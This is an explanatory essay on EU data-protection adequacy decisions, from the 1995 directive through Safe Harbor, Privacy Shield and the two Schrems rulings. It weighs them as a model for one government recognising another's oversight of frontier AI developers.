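# GDPR adequacy decisions as a template for recognizing equivalent foreign AI safety regimes

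## What an adequacy decision does, and why it is considered for AI

An adequacy decision is a formal finding by the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), that a country outside the European Economic Area (EEA) protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without further legal safeguards. The EEA consists of the EU's member states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and EU lawyers call any country outside it a third country. A decision can also cover a territory, a sector of a country's economy or an international organisation. EU law has provided for such findings since 1995, now under Article 45 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) lists sixteen countries and territories with adequacy decisions as of September 2026, including Japan, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States,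 plus the European Patent Organisation.

People who work on AI policy look at this procedure because governments now face a similar choice about the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Each government can supervise those companies itself or decide that another government already supervises them well enough.

### A customer list in an American cloud

A furniture retailer in Lyon that keeps its customer records with a cloud provider in Virginia is making an international data transfer, though its owner may not realise it. The GDPR does not define a transfer, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, supplied a definition. The EDPB's guide for small firms, *International data transfers*, lists three conditions that must all hold, and the retailer meets each of them. The sender must be subject to the GDPR,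 it must send the data or make it available to another organisation, and that organisation must be in a third country or be an international organisation.

The law restricts the transfer because supervision stops at the border. If the retailer mishandles the records in Lyon, a customer can complain to the French data protection authority, which can demand information, ban the processing and go to court. It has no such powers in Virginia. The European Union acknowledges in the GDPR's preamble that authorities may be unable to pursue complaints or investigate abroad. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, also reasoned in *Schrems* (2015) that companies could easily evade European protection by sending data elsewhere for processing. The court treated the sending itself as a use of data that takes place inside a member state, so the French authority can act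 against the retailer even where it has no power over the provider.

Without an adequacy decision, the retailer has to arrange the protection itself. It would normally sign standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that bind the foreign recipient to EU-style duties. It must also carry out a transfer impact assessment, its own check of whether foreign law would defeat the contract's protections, for instance by giving the government access to the data. For a transfer to the United States, this means a furniture shop has to assess American surveillance law. Large corporate groups can also use binding corporate rules, which are internal data rules that the authorities approve for transfers within the group. Exceptions exist for cases such as explicit consent, but the EDPB treats them as a last resort.

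An adequacy decision removes this extra work. The retailer may send the records to Virginia much as it would send them to Munich. It still needs a lawful reason to hold the data, proper security and a contract with the provider. It also has to monitor whether the decision is still in force.

The current decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. They join by self-certification, publicly declaring that they follow a set of principles, which makes the promise enforceable. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls this a part-adequacy decision and notes that only organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the US Department of Transportation can join. The retailer therefore has to look its provider up in a register. It can transfer the data if the provider is listed, and otherwise has to rely on contracts and assessments.

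The term "adequate" was undefined for years, until the CJEU held in *Schrems* that it requires essential equivalence, a stricter standard than the word suggests. A third country may use quite different means from the EU's, but its protection must be equivalent in substance and effective in practice. The Commission therefore has to examine what foreign authorities do as well as what foreign statutes provide.

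### Who grants a decision and who can end it

The Commission drafts the decision. The EDPB then gives a non-binding opinion, and representatives of the member states must approve the text before the Commission can adopt it. According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, may at any time ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision that oversteps the Commission's powers. After adoption, the Commission must monitor developments in the third country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection there is no longer adequate, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary.

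An adequacy decision binds national data protection authorities, so the French authority, for example, cannot rule that an approved country is inadequate. It must still carefully examine any complaint that makes this claim, and if it finds the complaint convincing, it must be able to take the matter to a national court. Only the Court of Justice can declare a Commission decision invalid, so the national court has to refer the question to it.

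This slow route from a single complaint to the highest court ended the first two EU–US arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. The Data Privacy Framework, adopted in 2023, is the third attempt. The Commission's incentives may be one reason the court has had to intervene so often. *Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* (Spatti, 2026), a survey of comparable findings across EU law, concludes that economic considerations led the Commission to accept American guarantees that were not always stringent.

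The US Department of Commerce issued the principles that companies followed under Safe Harbor, and it receives companies' certifications under the present framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, can act against a company that breaks its public promise. The CJEU observed of Safe Harbor that the FTC's powers extended only to commercial disputes. This limit proved important because the FTC had no power over a European's complaint about American intelligence agencies.

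### Four ways of treating foreign rules

Any government whose people buy from abroad has to decide how to treat foreign rules. It has broadly four options, and the EU uses all of them.

The EU can apply its own law abroad. A shop in Toronto that takes orders in Spanish, prices them in euros and ships to Madrid falls under the GDPR for those customers' data, even with no office in Europe. A Canadian website is not covered merely because people in Madrid can open it. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that track the behaviour of people in the EU. Such rules are hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Europe. Other governments can also apply their laws abroad, and the EU dislikes it when they do. The GDPR's preamble warns that foreign laws which directly regulate data processing in the member states may breach international law.

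A more ambitious option is harmonisation, in which jurisdictions adopt the same rules. The EU did this for data protection among its own members. Under its 1995 directive, national laws still differed enough to obstruct the movement of data, and the GDPR replaced them with one text that gives people the same rights and companies the same duties throughout the Union. Harmonisation on this scale needs a common legislature or a treaty, and Spatti notes that a treaty has not been possible in financial regulation or data protection.

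Under mutual recognition, by contrast, governments keep their different laws and agree to accept each other's. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2016) describes this as a transfer of authority. If a product or service is lawful in one participating country, companies may sell it in the others, and the country where it is sold leaves regulation to the seller's home country, on conditions both have agreed. Businesses then no longer have to satisfy two sets of rules. However, according to APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, mutual recognition depends on a high level of trust and may be viable only where the regimes have already converged.

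The remaining option is a one-sided equivalence finding. A government decides alone that another jurisdiction's rules and supervision achieve comparable protection, and it can later reverse that decision. This requires no treaty or promise in return. New Zealand accepted overseas agencies' authorisations for space activities, which gave it working regulation quickly and at low cost. *Unilateral action*, guidance from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), describes this case and the drawbacks of the approach. The country that grants recognition may get none back, has little influence over how the foreign rules develop, and may miss early warnings because nobody has to share information with it. Its own expertise can also decline, which makes it a worse judge of the regime it relies on.

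Adequacy is a one-sided equivalence finding. The Commission declares it without a bilateral agreement, must keep monitoring the third country afterwards and can revoke it. A country that loses its status has no legal means of challenging the loss. In practice, the Commission negotiates with the government concerned, and countries have improved their data laws during such talks. Brazil's regulator also issued its own recognition to match the EU's decision of January 2026. Spatti places equivalence closer to multilateral cooperation than to unilateralism, because without it foreign companies would have to follow EU law in full. This is a fair description of what foreign companies gain, but it fits the distribution of power less well, since the EU still sets the standard, judges whether the other country meets it and decides when the arrangement ends.

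Spatti also separates findings about a country from findings about a single firm. Most adequacy decisions concern a country. The US decision combines the two, because the Commission assessed a national framework that covers only companies that opt in.

### The same problem in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators have had trouble defining capability directly, so they usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets the threshold for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs during training. Christoph (2026) explains in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that this threshold is a proxy, based on the assumption that the models needing the most computation are the most likely to pose large-scale risks. A jurisdiction's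 AI oversight regime consists of its rules for the developers of such models and the bodies that check compliance and enforce those rules.

A developer that sells worldwide falls under several of these regimes at once, since the EU has its AI Act and a number of US states have passed their own laws. Christoph imagines the compliance team at one such company preparing its first safety report under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The team has to document how it tested the model, under what conditions outsiders tried to make it misbehave, how it judged the most serious risks and how it will report incidents. Much of this would interest a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore too. But those regulators cannot simply reuse a report written for Brussels, because there are no agreed standards for how to run such tests, and if every jurisdiction designs its own template, the team may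 end up preparing five different packages. The example is hypothetical and comes from an opinion piece, and Christoph does not measure the burden of duplication. Duplication probably does more than add paperwork, though, because qualified outside evaluators are scarce and repeated tests take up their time.

Christoph proposes a modest remedy in which regulators agree on what an evaluation report must contain, but each still decides for itself whether the results are good enough. An equivalence finding would go further, because a developer's compliance with one regime would count in another.

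Regulators, by contrast, worry that a developer facing strict rules may move, or threaten to move, to a place with lax ones. The EU limits data transfers because of a similar fear, that protection at home means little if a company can avoid it by doing the work abroad. For AI, the risk depends on what brings a developer under a law. A rule that covers every model sold in a market applies wherever the developer is based, much as the GDPR applies to the shop in Toronto, but a developer can escape a rule tied to the place of development by moving. Even a rule based on sales is hard to enforce when the staff, records and computers are all in another country, and the regulator then needs help from the government there.

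An equivalence finding spares developers duplicate work, but only if their home regime meets the standard, so a government that wants this benefit for its companies has a reason to supervise them properly. If the recognising government is too generous, perhaps because it wants a trade deal or a quick settlement, the weakest regime on its list becomes the obvious place to set up. Developers can then use the finding to avoid stricter supervision, which it was meant to prevent.

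An adequacy decision lifts a restriction on sending data out of Europe, but it does not excuse an American company that serves customers in the EU from following the GDPR itself. A comparable finding for AI would have to grant that exemption, so a legislature could not copy the GDPR's procedure word for word. It would need what lawyers call a deemed-compliance clause, under which a company that follows another authority's equivalent rule counts as having followed the domestic one.

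A government might examine another jurisdiction's oversight of frontier AI as the Commission examines foreign data protection. It would certify the oversight as comparable, let developers rely on the certificate, and withdraw it if the facts changed. Whether this would work depends largely on whether there is a settled standard to compare against and whether an outsider can find out how a foreign supervisor behaves in practice. It also matters who, if anyone, could overturn a finding made for the wrong reasons.

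## 1995 to 2015: the first adequacy rule, Safe Harbor and its invalidation

### The 1995 directive

The EU's first general data protection law, Directive 95/46/EC, dates from October 1995 and took effect three years later. Article 25 allowed personal data to go to a third country only if that country ensured "an adequate level of protection". It did not define the phrase, but it required assessors to consider all the circumstances of a transfer, including the nature of the data, the purpose and duration of the processing, the destination country's laws, and any professional rules and security measures that people there actually followed.

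Both the member states and the Commission could make this assessment. If the Commission found a country inadequate, the member states had to block transfers of the same type, and the Commission had to seek a remedy through negotiation. Article 25(6) also allowed the Commission to find a country adequate, which obliged the member states to permit transfers there. The Commission could do so only if the country's domestic law or international commitments ensured adequate protection, and the Safe Harbor case was eventually decided on that condition.

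The directive used "equivalent" as the standard for protection among member states. Its drafters deliberately chose the looser term "adequate" for third countries because it left some flexibility, as the legal scholar Christopher Kuner (2015) pointed out.

Article 26 dealt with countries that failed the test. Data could still go there if the person consented, if a contract with that person required it, or on a few other grounds such as legal claims and vital interests. A member state could also authorise a transfer if the exporter supplied its own safeguards, usually in a contract, and the Commission could approve standard clauses for the purpose. The Article 29 Working Party's *Transfers of personal data to third countries* (1998) shows how narrow the exceptions were with the example of a Portuguese traveller who uses a wheelchair and books a flight with a foreign airline. The airline needs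 to know about the wheelchair to carry him, so the contract exception covers sending that detail abroad, but not keeping it in the airline's passenger database indefinitely, which would require his consent.

### Rules on paper and rules in practice

The Working Party brought together the national data protection authorities until the EDPB replaced it in 2018. It adopted this paper, usually called WP12, three months before the directive took effect. WP12 became the standard method for judging foreign law, and the Commission still cited it in its 2003 adequacy decision on Argentina.

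WP12 divides adequacy into the content of a country's rules and the means of making them effective. The Working Party drew six core principles for content from the directive and older international texts, chiefly the 1980 guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a 1981 Council of Europe convention. Organisations should use data only for compatible purposes, keep it accurate and proportionate, tell people what they are doing with it, and secure it. People should be able to see and correct their data and sometimes object to its use, and recipients should pass data on only to others bound by adequate rules. The Working Party called this a minimum list and expected assessors to lengthen or shorten it according to the risk of the transfer.

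Enforcement was harder to reduce to a list. European countries relied on statutes and independent supervisory authorities, but many other countries had no such authority. The Working Party therefore set three goals for enforcement that a country could reach by its own means: a good level of compliance, help for individuals who want to use their rights, and redress when someone breaks the rules.

The Working Party applied the same test to industry codes. It thought a code's content was fairly easy to check, but that finding out whether the code worked meant asking who investigated complaints, whether an outsider audited the members, and whether an expelled company could keep trading. It also distinguished sanctions that only make a company correct its practice from sanctions that punish it, because only punishment gives companies a reason to comply before someone catches them.

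One of the paper's worked examples closely anticipates the American arrangement. A British credit agency sends a customer's history to its sister agency in "Country A", a prosperous federal democracy with effective courts and a "litigation culture". Country A has a federal law on credit reports, and the sister agency has a privacy policy. The law gives people good rights to see and correct their files, but lets the agency use the data for marketing and does not restrict onward transfers to other countries. Nobody outside the agency can enforce its policy. The Working Party judged the protection inadequate, but added that its verdict could change if a public body had the power to prosecute a company for "unfair and deceptive" practices when it broke its own published policy. The FTC has this power in the United States, and Safe Harbor relied on it two years later.

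WP12 also identified the problem that later led to Safe Harbor's invalidation. A contract between an exporter and a foreign recipient cannot stop the recipient's government from demanding the data, and the Working Party saw "no easy way to overcome this difficulty". It concluded that contracts could not make transfers safe where state powers of access exceeded internationally accepted human rights standards. A footnote adds that the extent of those powers also matters when assessing a whole country.

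### A country without a general privacy law

The directive seemed to call for judgments on individual transfers. Raab, Bennett and colleagues (1998) tested a method for making them on thirty transfers, covering five kinds of data and six countries. No authority could do the same for the huge number of transfers leaving Europe every day, so the Working Party recommended that the Commission list whole countries, or sectors within them, as adequate and add to the list over time. It foresaw that a government missing from the list might take offence, even if nobody had yet examined its law.

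The European Commission recognised Switzerland and Hungary, which was then outside the EU, on 26 July 2000. Canada followed in 2001, for businesses covered by its federal privacy statute, and Argentina in 2003. Kuner counted only six decisions for countries outside the European region in the seventeen years after the directive took effect, including the one for the United States.

The United States could not follow the Swiss route because it had no comprehensive privacy statute, as Brookings' *None of Your Business* (1998) noted. Congress had passed laws for particular kinds of records, such as credit reports and video rentals. The states had added their own laws, and industry codes covered some of the rest. In January 1999 the Article 29 Working Party concluded that this "patchwork" could not be relied on in all cases, in an opinion annexed to its *Working document on the current state of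 play of the ongoing discussions* (1999).

In November 1998, the US Department of Commerce proposed to get round the problem by publishing privacy principles that companies could choose to follow for European data, instead of asking Congress for a general law. The Commission would then recognise the principles, and the companies bound by them, without having to approve American law as a whole. The Working Party welcomed the idea of a benchmark but objected to much of the draft. It thought that letting companies certify themselves without an independent check seriously weakened the scheme's credibility, and it complained of exceptions as vague as "risk management" and "information security".

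The department removed those two phrases in April 1999 but kept an exception for American regulation. The Working Party called the exception too wide and its limits unforeseeable. In July it repeated its concern that American authorities could set the principles aside by regulation without giving privacy proper weight.

The final principles covered the same ground as WP12 but were weaker on several points:

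| WP12's principle | Safe Harbor's version |
|---|---|
| Use data only for purposes compatible with the transfer | A company could change the purpose if it let people opt out; sensitive data needed an opt-in |
| Keep data accurate, relevant and not excessive | Data had to be relevant, and companies had to take reasonable steps to keep it accurate |
| Tell people who is using their data and why | Companies had to give notice when first asking for data, or as soon afterwards as practicable |
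| Secure the data | Companies had to take reasonable precautions |
| Let people see and correct their data, and sometimes object | People could see and correct it, unless this imposed a disproportionate burden or violated someone else's rights |
| Pass data on only to recipients under adequate rules | Companies could pass data to third parties after notice and an opt-out; agents had to accept comparable duties |

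### Decision 2000/520

The European Commission recognised these principles in its *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000* (2000), formally Decision 2000/520/EC, and gave member states ninety days to comply. Article 1 declared that the principles, read with a set of official questions and answers, ensured adequate protection for data sent to participating American organisations. Each organisation had to commit publicly to the principles and be subject to the jurisdiction of the FTC or another listed government body with power to act against deceptive practices. Banks and telecommunications companies were outside the scheme because neither the FTC nor the Department of Transportation supervised them.

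An annex let companies depart from the Safe Harbor principles as far as national security, the public interest or law enforcement required. The Department of Commerce explained in another annex that where American law imposed a conflicting duty, companies inside and outside the scheme "must comply with the law". Such an exception was not unusual, because the directive also let member states restrict privacy for security reasons. But the Commission recorded no inquiry into how much data American agencies could demand, or whether Europeans could object.

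Article 3 allowed national authorities to suspend transfers to a company if an American body had found it in breach of the principles. Otherwise they had to show that a breach was substantially likely, that the American enforcer was failing to deal with it, that people faced an imminent risk of grave harm, and that the company had received notice and a chance to respond. These conditions all concerned companies that broke the principles. A company that gave data to an intelligence agency under a valid American order could plausibly argue that it had complied with them, because their exception allowed the disclosure.

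Three weeks earlier, the European Parliament (2000) had passed a resolution demanding an individual right of appeal to an independent public body and an obligation on companies to pay compensation. Parliament also asked why American law should protect Europeans' data differently from Americans', and warned that courts might treat the exchange of letters with Washington as an international agreement concluded without its assent. The Commission went ahead anyway. According to Pinsent Masons, Parliament had asked for better remedies but had not found that the Commission would exceed its powers. Parliament could formally object only on that ground, so its criticisms of the protection itself were not binding.

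### From the Snowden disclosures to Luxembourg

Safe Harbor had more than 3,200 certified companies by September 2013. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described large-scale surveillance programmes, including PRISM, through which the NSA obtained data from major internet companies.

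Max Schrems, an Austrian who had used Facebook since 2008, complained to the Irish Data Protection Commissioner on 25 June 2013. Facebook's European users had contracts with an Irish subsidiary, which sent some or all of their data to servers in the United States. Schrems asked the Commissioner to stop these transfers, arguing that American law and practice did not protect the data from surveillance. The Commissioner rejected the complaint without investigating it. He saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's own data, and he believed that Decision 2000/520 had already settled whether American protection was adequate.

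The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015) quotes at length the European Commission's own criticisms of Safe Harbor. In November 2013 the Commission reported that every company involved in PRISM appeared to be Safe Harbor certified and that the scheme had become a channel through which data reached American intelligence agencies. It found that American safeguards mostly protected US citizens and legal residents, and that nobody could use the courts to see or erase data collected under the surveillance programmes. The Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was, but it thought that revoking the decision would harm the companies that used it, so it opened talks with Washington and left the decision in force.

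Schrems challenged the Commissioner's refusal in the Irish High Court. The judge accepted that surveillance served necessary aims but found that the disclosures had shown "significant over-reach" by the NSA and other agencies, which were supervised only in secret proceedings where one side was heard. In July 2014 the High Court asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision absolutely bound a national authority, or whether the authority could or must investigate for itself.

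### The judgment of 6 October 2015

In Case C-362/14, now known as Schrems I, fifteen judges of the Court of Justice first considered the powers of national authorities. The Charter, the EU's bill of rights, requires independent authorities to supervise data protection, and the judges held that a Commission decision cannot take that task away. The Irish Commissioner therefore had to examine Schrems's complaint, although only the Court of Justice could declare the Safe Harbor decision invalid. The judges added that a complainant must be able to challenge a rejection before a national court, so a national authority cannot by itself keep the question from reaching the Court of Justice.

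Kuner had feared that local investigations would break up the common European approach, because the Irish and British authorities differed so much from stricter ones in Germany. The ruling largely addresses this concern by allowing only one court to invalidate an adequacy decision. It also lets a single user force a review that the Commission would rather avoid.

After answering the Irish court's questions, the judges also decided whether Decision 2000/520 was valid. Schrems had not formally contested it, although the Irish court had observed that his complaint amounted to a challenge. The judges first held that "adequate" protection meant protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own. They reasoned that Article 25(6) required a country to "ensure" protection of people's basic rights, and that the Charter's high level of protection had to continue when data left Europe.

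WP12 had already considered whether foreign rules worked in practice, and Parliament's resolution of 2000 said that a third country need not copy the EU's rules as long as it protected people effectively. The judges raised the level of protection required. WP12 compared foreign law with a minimum core, mostly shared with international texts, while the judges compared it with everything the directive and the Charter guaranteed inside the EU. When the Court's adviser proposed the same reading, Kuner objected that it erased the drafters' distinction between "adequate" and "equivalent". The objection is strong as a point about the directive's history, but the judges' answer rests on the Charter, which the EU proclaimed only in December 2000 and which became binding in 2009. A foreign regime recognised as equivalent can therefore fall short because the EU's own standard has risen, even if nothing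 has changed abroad.

The Commission must therefore examine foreign practice as well as foreign rules, and check that an adequacy finding is still justified, both periodically and whenever evidence raises a doubt. A court reviewing a finding must consider what has happened since it was adopted. The judges added that the Commission has little discretion and that review should be strict, because privacy is a fundamental right and a mistaken finding can affect very many people.

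Decision 2000/520 failed this review mainly because it contained no finding about American rules limiting government interference with people's data, or about effective legal protection against such interference. The principles bound companies but not American public authorities, and the exception required companies to disregard them whenever they conflicted with American security requirements. The judges accepted that self-certification could in principle support an adequacy decision, provided that someone effectively detects and punishes violations. They also relied on the Commission's own 2013 reports, which described access beyond what national security strictly required.

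The judgment's best-known passages concern the essence of two Charter rights. Governments may normally limit a right for a good enough reason if the limit is proportionate, but no limit may destroy the right's essence. The judges held that legislation giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life in Article 7. They also held that legislation giving people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about them violates the essence of the right to judicial protection in Article 47. Better privacy rules for companies could not have fixed either problem.

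The judges struck down Article 1 on the formal ground that the Commission had never stated that the United States in fact ensured adequate protection through its law or its international commitments. They did not analyse the American surveillance statutes or declare American protection inadequate, and they found no need to examine the content of the Safe Harbor principles. They also struck down Article 3, because the Commission had no power to restrict what national authorities could investigate. Kuner had read that article more generously and thought a determined authority could have met its conditions. Since the rest of the decision could not stand without these two articles, the whole decision was invalid.

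Thousands of companies then had to find another legal basis for their transfers, and most turned to contracts. Kuner had pointed out before the ruling that contracts protected data from intelligence agencies no better than Safe Harbor did. The Court of Justice took up that problem in 2020.

### The double-standard objection

Many critics complained that Europe was asking more of the United States than of its own member states. Kuner made this argument a week before the judgment, in response to Advocate General Yves Bot's opinion advising the Court to strike Safe Harbor down. Bot faulted the scheme because no independent data protection authority could monitor American intelligence agencies. But the directive did not apply to state security, so it gave European data protection authorities no such power over their own countries' agencies.

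The argument soon had political effects. The Register (2016) described American impatience with what looked like European posturing, and reported that a Texan senator had amended a bill on redress for Europeans to restrict their ability to sue the US government. The argument resurfaced with more evidence after the Court's second transatlantic ruling. The Law Society of Ireland's *Schrems ruling* cites the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights for the claim that only a small fraction of member states give their own citizens the protections demanded of the United States.

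The imbalance comes partly from the limits of EU law. The treaties leave national security largely to the member states, whereas the Court of Justice can fully review an adequacy decision because it is an act of the Commission. *The oracle at Luxembourg* (2021) explains that the transfer rules therefore give the Court more leverage over American intelligence practices than over those of the member states. The AI Act also excludes systems used solely for military or national security purposes, so the EU would face the same complaint if it required another country's AI regime to cover that country's security agencies.

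In the Court's defence, it had already applied similar standards to the EU's own legislation. Much of its reasoning in Schrems I comes from *Digital Rights Ireland*, a 2014 judgment in which it struck down an EU directive requiring telecommunications companies to store records of everyone's communications. This shows that the Court did not reserve strict scrutiny for foreign law, but the 2014 judgment did not cover the member states' intelligence services.

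The US government argued that European agencies' direct access to data lay wholly outside EU law, which left no European standard to compare American practice with. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Squaring the Circle* (2021) replies that the European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state. A person under surveillance by a European intelligence service can therefore complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has no jurisdiction over the United States. The paper also concedes that it is unclear whether the convention applies to international surveillance. Its reply is therefore weakest for the kind of surveillance Schrems complained about, in which an intelligence agency collects the communications of people in other countries.

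## 2016 to 2020: Privacy Shield and the second invalidation

The Commission had been negotiating a stronger version of Safe Harbor with Washington since January 2014, and the October 2015 ruling sped up the talks. The two sides reached a political agreement in February 2016, and the Commission adopted the new arrangement, Privacy Shield, on 12 July. American companies still joined by self-certification and still had to set the privacy principles aside where national security required it. The main change was that the Commission now examined what American agencies could do with the data.

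### Two surveillance powers

Most of the argument was about two sources of American surveillance power. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2016), the legal act behind Privacy Shield, describes both.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of companies in the United States. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the certification but not the individual targets. NSA analysts choose the targets and the "selectors" that identify them, such as email addresses. Under PRISM, internet companies must hand over communications to and from a selector. Under a second programme, UPSTREAM, the companies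 that run the internet's main cables and switches must let the NSA copy and filter passing traffic. PRISM supplied more than 90% of the communications acquired under Section 702, according to a declassified court opinion from 2011.

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, sets general rules for American intelligence work, and collection under it does not require a company's cooperation. The Irish High Court later found that the order allowed the NSA to tap cables on the Atlantic floor and take data on its way to the United States, before the data became subject to FISA. No statute governed this collection and no court supervised it.

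### What Washington promised

Safe Harbor was invalidated because the Commission had made no finding about government access to personal data. The Privacy Shield decision, formally Decision 2016/1250, has sixty-nine numbered paragraphs on the subject. Much of the evidence consists of letters from the US government. In a long one, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assured the Commission that US intelligence agencies did not engage in indiscriminate surveillance of anyone, "including ordinary European citizens".

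The limits came mostly from Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which President Obama issued in January 2014. It required agencies to keep their collection "as tailored as feasible" and to protect foreigners' personal information too. Agencies could still collect in bulk, without a selector to single out a target, when technical or operational reasons prevented narrower collection. They could use bulk data for only six purposes, including countering espionage, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The European Commission admitted that the directive did not use the EU's legal terms, but thought it captured the essence of necessity and proportionality.

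The Commission acknowledged that Europeans had no legal redress for at least some surveillance, including under Executive Order 12333. Even where American law let foreigners sue, courts would reject claims from anyone who could not show that the surveillance had affected them, which is difficult when surveillance is secret. To fill this gap, the State Department created a Privacy Shield Ombudsperson and gave the role to one of its under-secretaries. Europeans could complain through an authority at home without having to prove that they had been surveilled. The Ombudsperson would ask existing oversight bodies to investigate, and would then confirm that the agencies had obeyed American law or corrected a violation.

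The Commission also promised to review the arrangement every year with American officials, including some from the intelligence agencies, and to publish a report. If it found that protection had weakened, it would give the US a deadline to fix the problem before starting to suspend or repeal the decision.

### Reviews and warnings

The first review took place in Washington in September 2017, and the Commission published its report, *The first annual review of the functioning of the EU–U.S. Privacy Shield* (2017), a month later. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *EU Commission Releases Report on First Annual Review*, the report found that protection was still adequate and that the American authorities had put the necessary structures in place. The news site EUbusiness reported that the Commission wanted a permanent Ombudsperson as soon as possible, because the new remedy still had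 no permanent head more than a year after Privacy Shield was approved. The Commission also wanted the United States to fill the empty seats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency on which the Ombudsperson was supposed to rely. It asked Congress to write PPD-28's protections into Section 702 when the law came up for renewal, but Congress renewed it early in 2018 without them.

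The national data protection authorities attended the same review and were less satisfied. The Article 29 Working Party saw progress since Safe Harbor but listed "significant concerns", according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Privacy Regulator Group's First Annual Privacy Shield Report* (2018). It wanted some of them, including the appointment of an independent Ombudsperson, resolved by 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. In January 2019 its successor, the EDPB, still could not conclude that the Ombudsperson had enough power to obtain information and correct violations.

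Parliament went further in July 2018, resolving by 303 votes to 223, with 29 abstentions, that Privacy Shield did not provide adequate protection (European Parliament, *The adequacy of the protection afforded by the EU-US Privacy Shield*). It asked the Commission to suspend the arrangement unless the United States complied fully by 1 September. *Cambridge Analytica Privacy Shield* (2018), by EPIC, an American privacy group that later intervened in the court case, gives Parliament's reasons, including the renewal of Section 702, the vacancies on the oversight board, and the CLOUD Act, a new law allowing American police to obtain data stored in Europe. Parliament also cited the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data on 87 million Facebook users, which had little to do with government access.

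Parliament's deadline passed without effect. Only the Commission or the Court of Justice could end Privacy Shield, as the National Law Review's *European Parliament Sets a Deadline for Reforming Privacy Shield* (2018) explained to worried companies on the day of the vote. The Commission again found protection adequate in its 2018 and 2019 reviews.

### How the case reached Luxembourg again

Schrems's second case began as a challenge to standard contractual clauses, not to Privacy Shield. After the 2015 ruling, the Irish Data Protection Commissioner reopened his complaint, and Facebook explained that it sent much of its European data to the United States under these clauses. Schrems then asked the Commissioner to stop those transfers. She provisionally concluded that American law failed to protect Europeans and that the clauses could not fix this because they did not bind American authorities.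 In May 2016, six weeks before the Commission adopted Privacy Shield, she asked the Irish High Court to refer the question of the clauses' validity to the Court of Justice.

The High Court heard evidence on American surveillance, and the US government took part in the case. In May 2018 the High Court sent eleven questions to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, including whether the Ombudsperson gave Europeans a proper remedy. Facebook also relied on Privacy Shield, arguing that the Commission's favourable finding about American law bound the Irish Commissioner even when data moved under a contract. The Court of Justice therefore decided to examine whether that finding was valid.

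### The judgment of 16 July 2020

In *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), Case C-311/18, usually called Schrems II, the Court of Justice of the European Union first addressed the objection that national security lies outside EU law. It held that the treaties reserve national security only to the member states, so the GDPR covers a commercial transfer even if a foreign intelligence agency may later read the data. The High Court had also asked whether to compare American law with EU law or with the member states' own laws and practices, and the Court of Justice chose the GDPR and the Charter. That settled the double-standard argument in law but did not satisfy the critics. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, called the judgment a mix of "judicial imperialism and Eurocentric hypocrisy".

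The judges asked whether American law limited surveillance programmes to what was strictly necessary. Under the Charter, a law that permits interference with privacy must itself define how far the interference may go and set clear, precise rules and minimum safeguards. Section 702 failed because it set no limits on the power to run surveillance programmes for foreign intelligence and offered no guarantees to the foreigners they might target. The surveillance court checked the purpose of a programme but not whether the agencies had chosen its targets properly. PPD-28 bound the agencies, but the US government conceded that it gave individuals no rights they could enforce in court.

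Executive Order 12333 failed on similar grounds, because it also gave individuals no enforceable rights and PPD-28 allowed bulk collection of data in transit without any judicial review or sufficiently clear limits. The Court also treated the lack of any redress under the order as enough to rule out equivalent protection under Article 47. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, therefore understates the ruling by writing that the Court mentioned the order only in passing.

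The Commission and the judges disagreed little about the facts. The judges took their descriptions of the surveillance court and the gap in remedies from the Commission's decision. The Commission had accepted internal policy and official assurances as limits on the agencies, but the judges wanted limits that were set out in law and that a person under surveillance could enforce.

The judges rejected the Ombudsperson for the same reason. People must be able to go to an independent and impartial court to see their personal data or have it corrected or erased. The Secretary of State appointed the Ombudsperson, who worked in the State Department and reported to the Secretary. Nothing in the decision protected the Ombudsperson from dismissal. The US government had promised that agencies would correct any violation the Ombudsperson found. But the judges saw no sign that the Ombudsperson could issue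 binding orders to the agencies, and no legal safeguard that complainants could invoke if agencies broke this promise.

Privacy Shield ended that day. The Court of Justice can keep an invalid act in force for a time to avoid a legal vacuum, but it found no vacuum here because Article 49 of the GDPR still allowed some transfers without an adequacy decision. Article 49 contains only last-resort exceptions, so it was little help to a company moving customer records every day.

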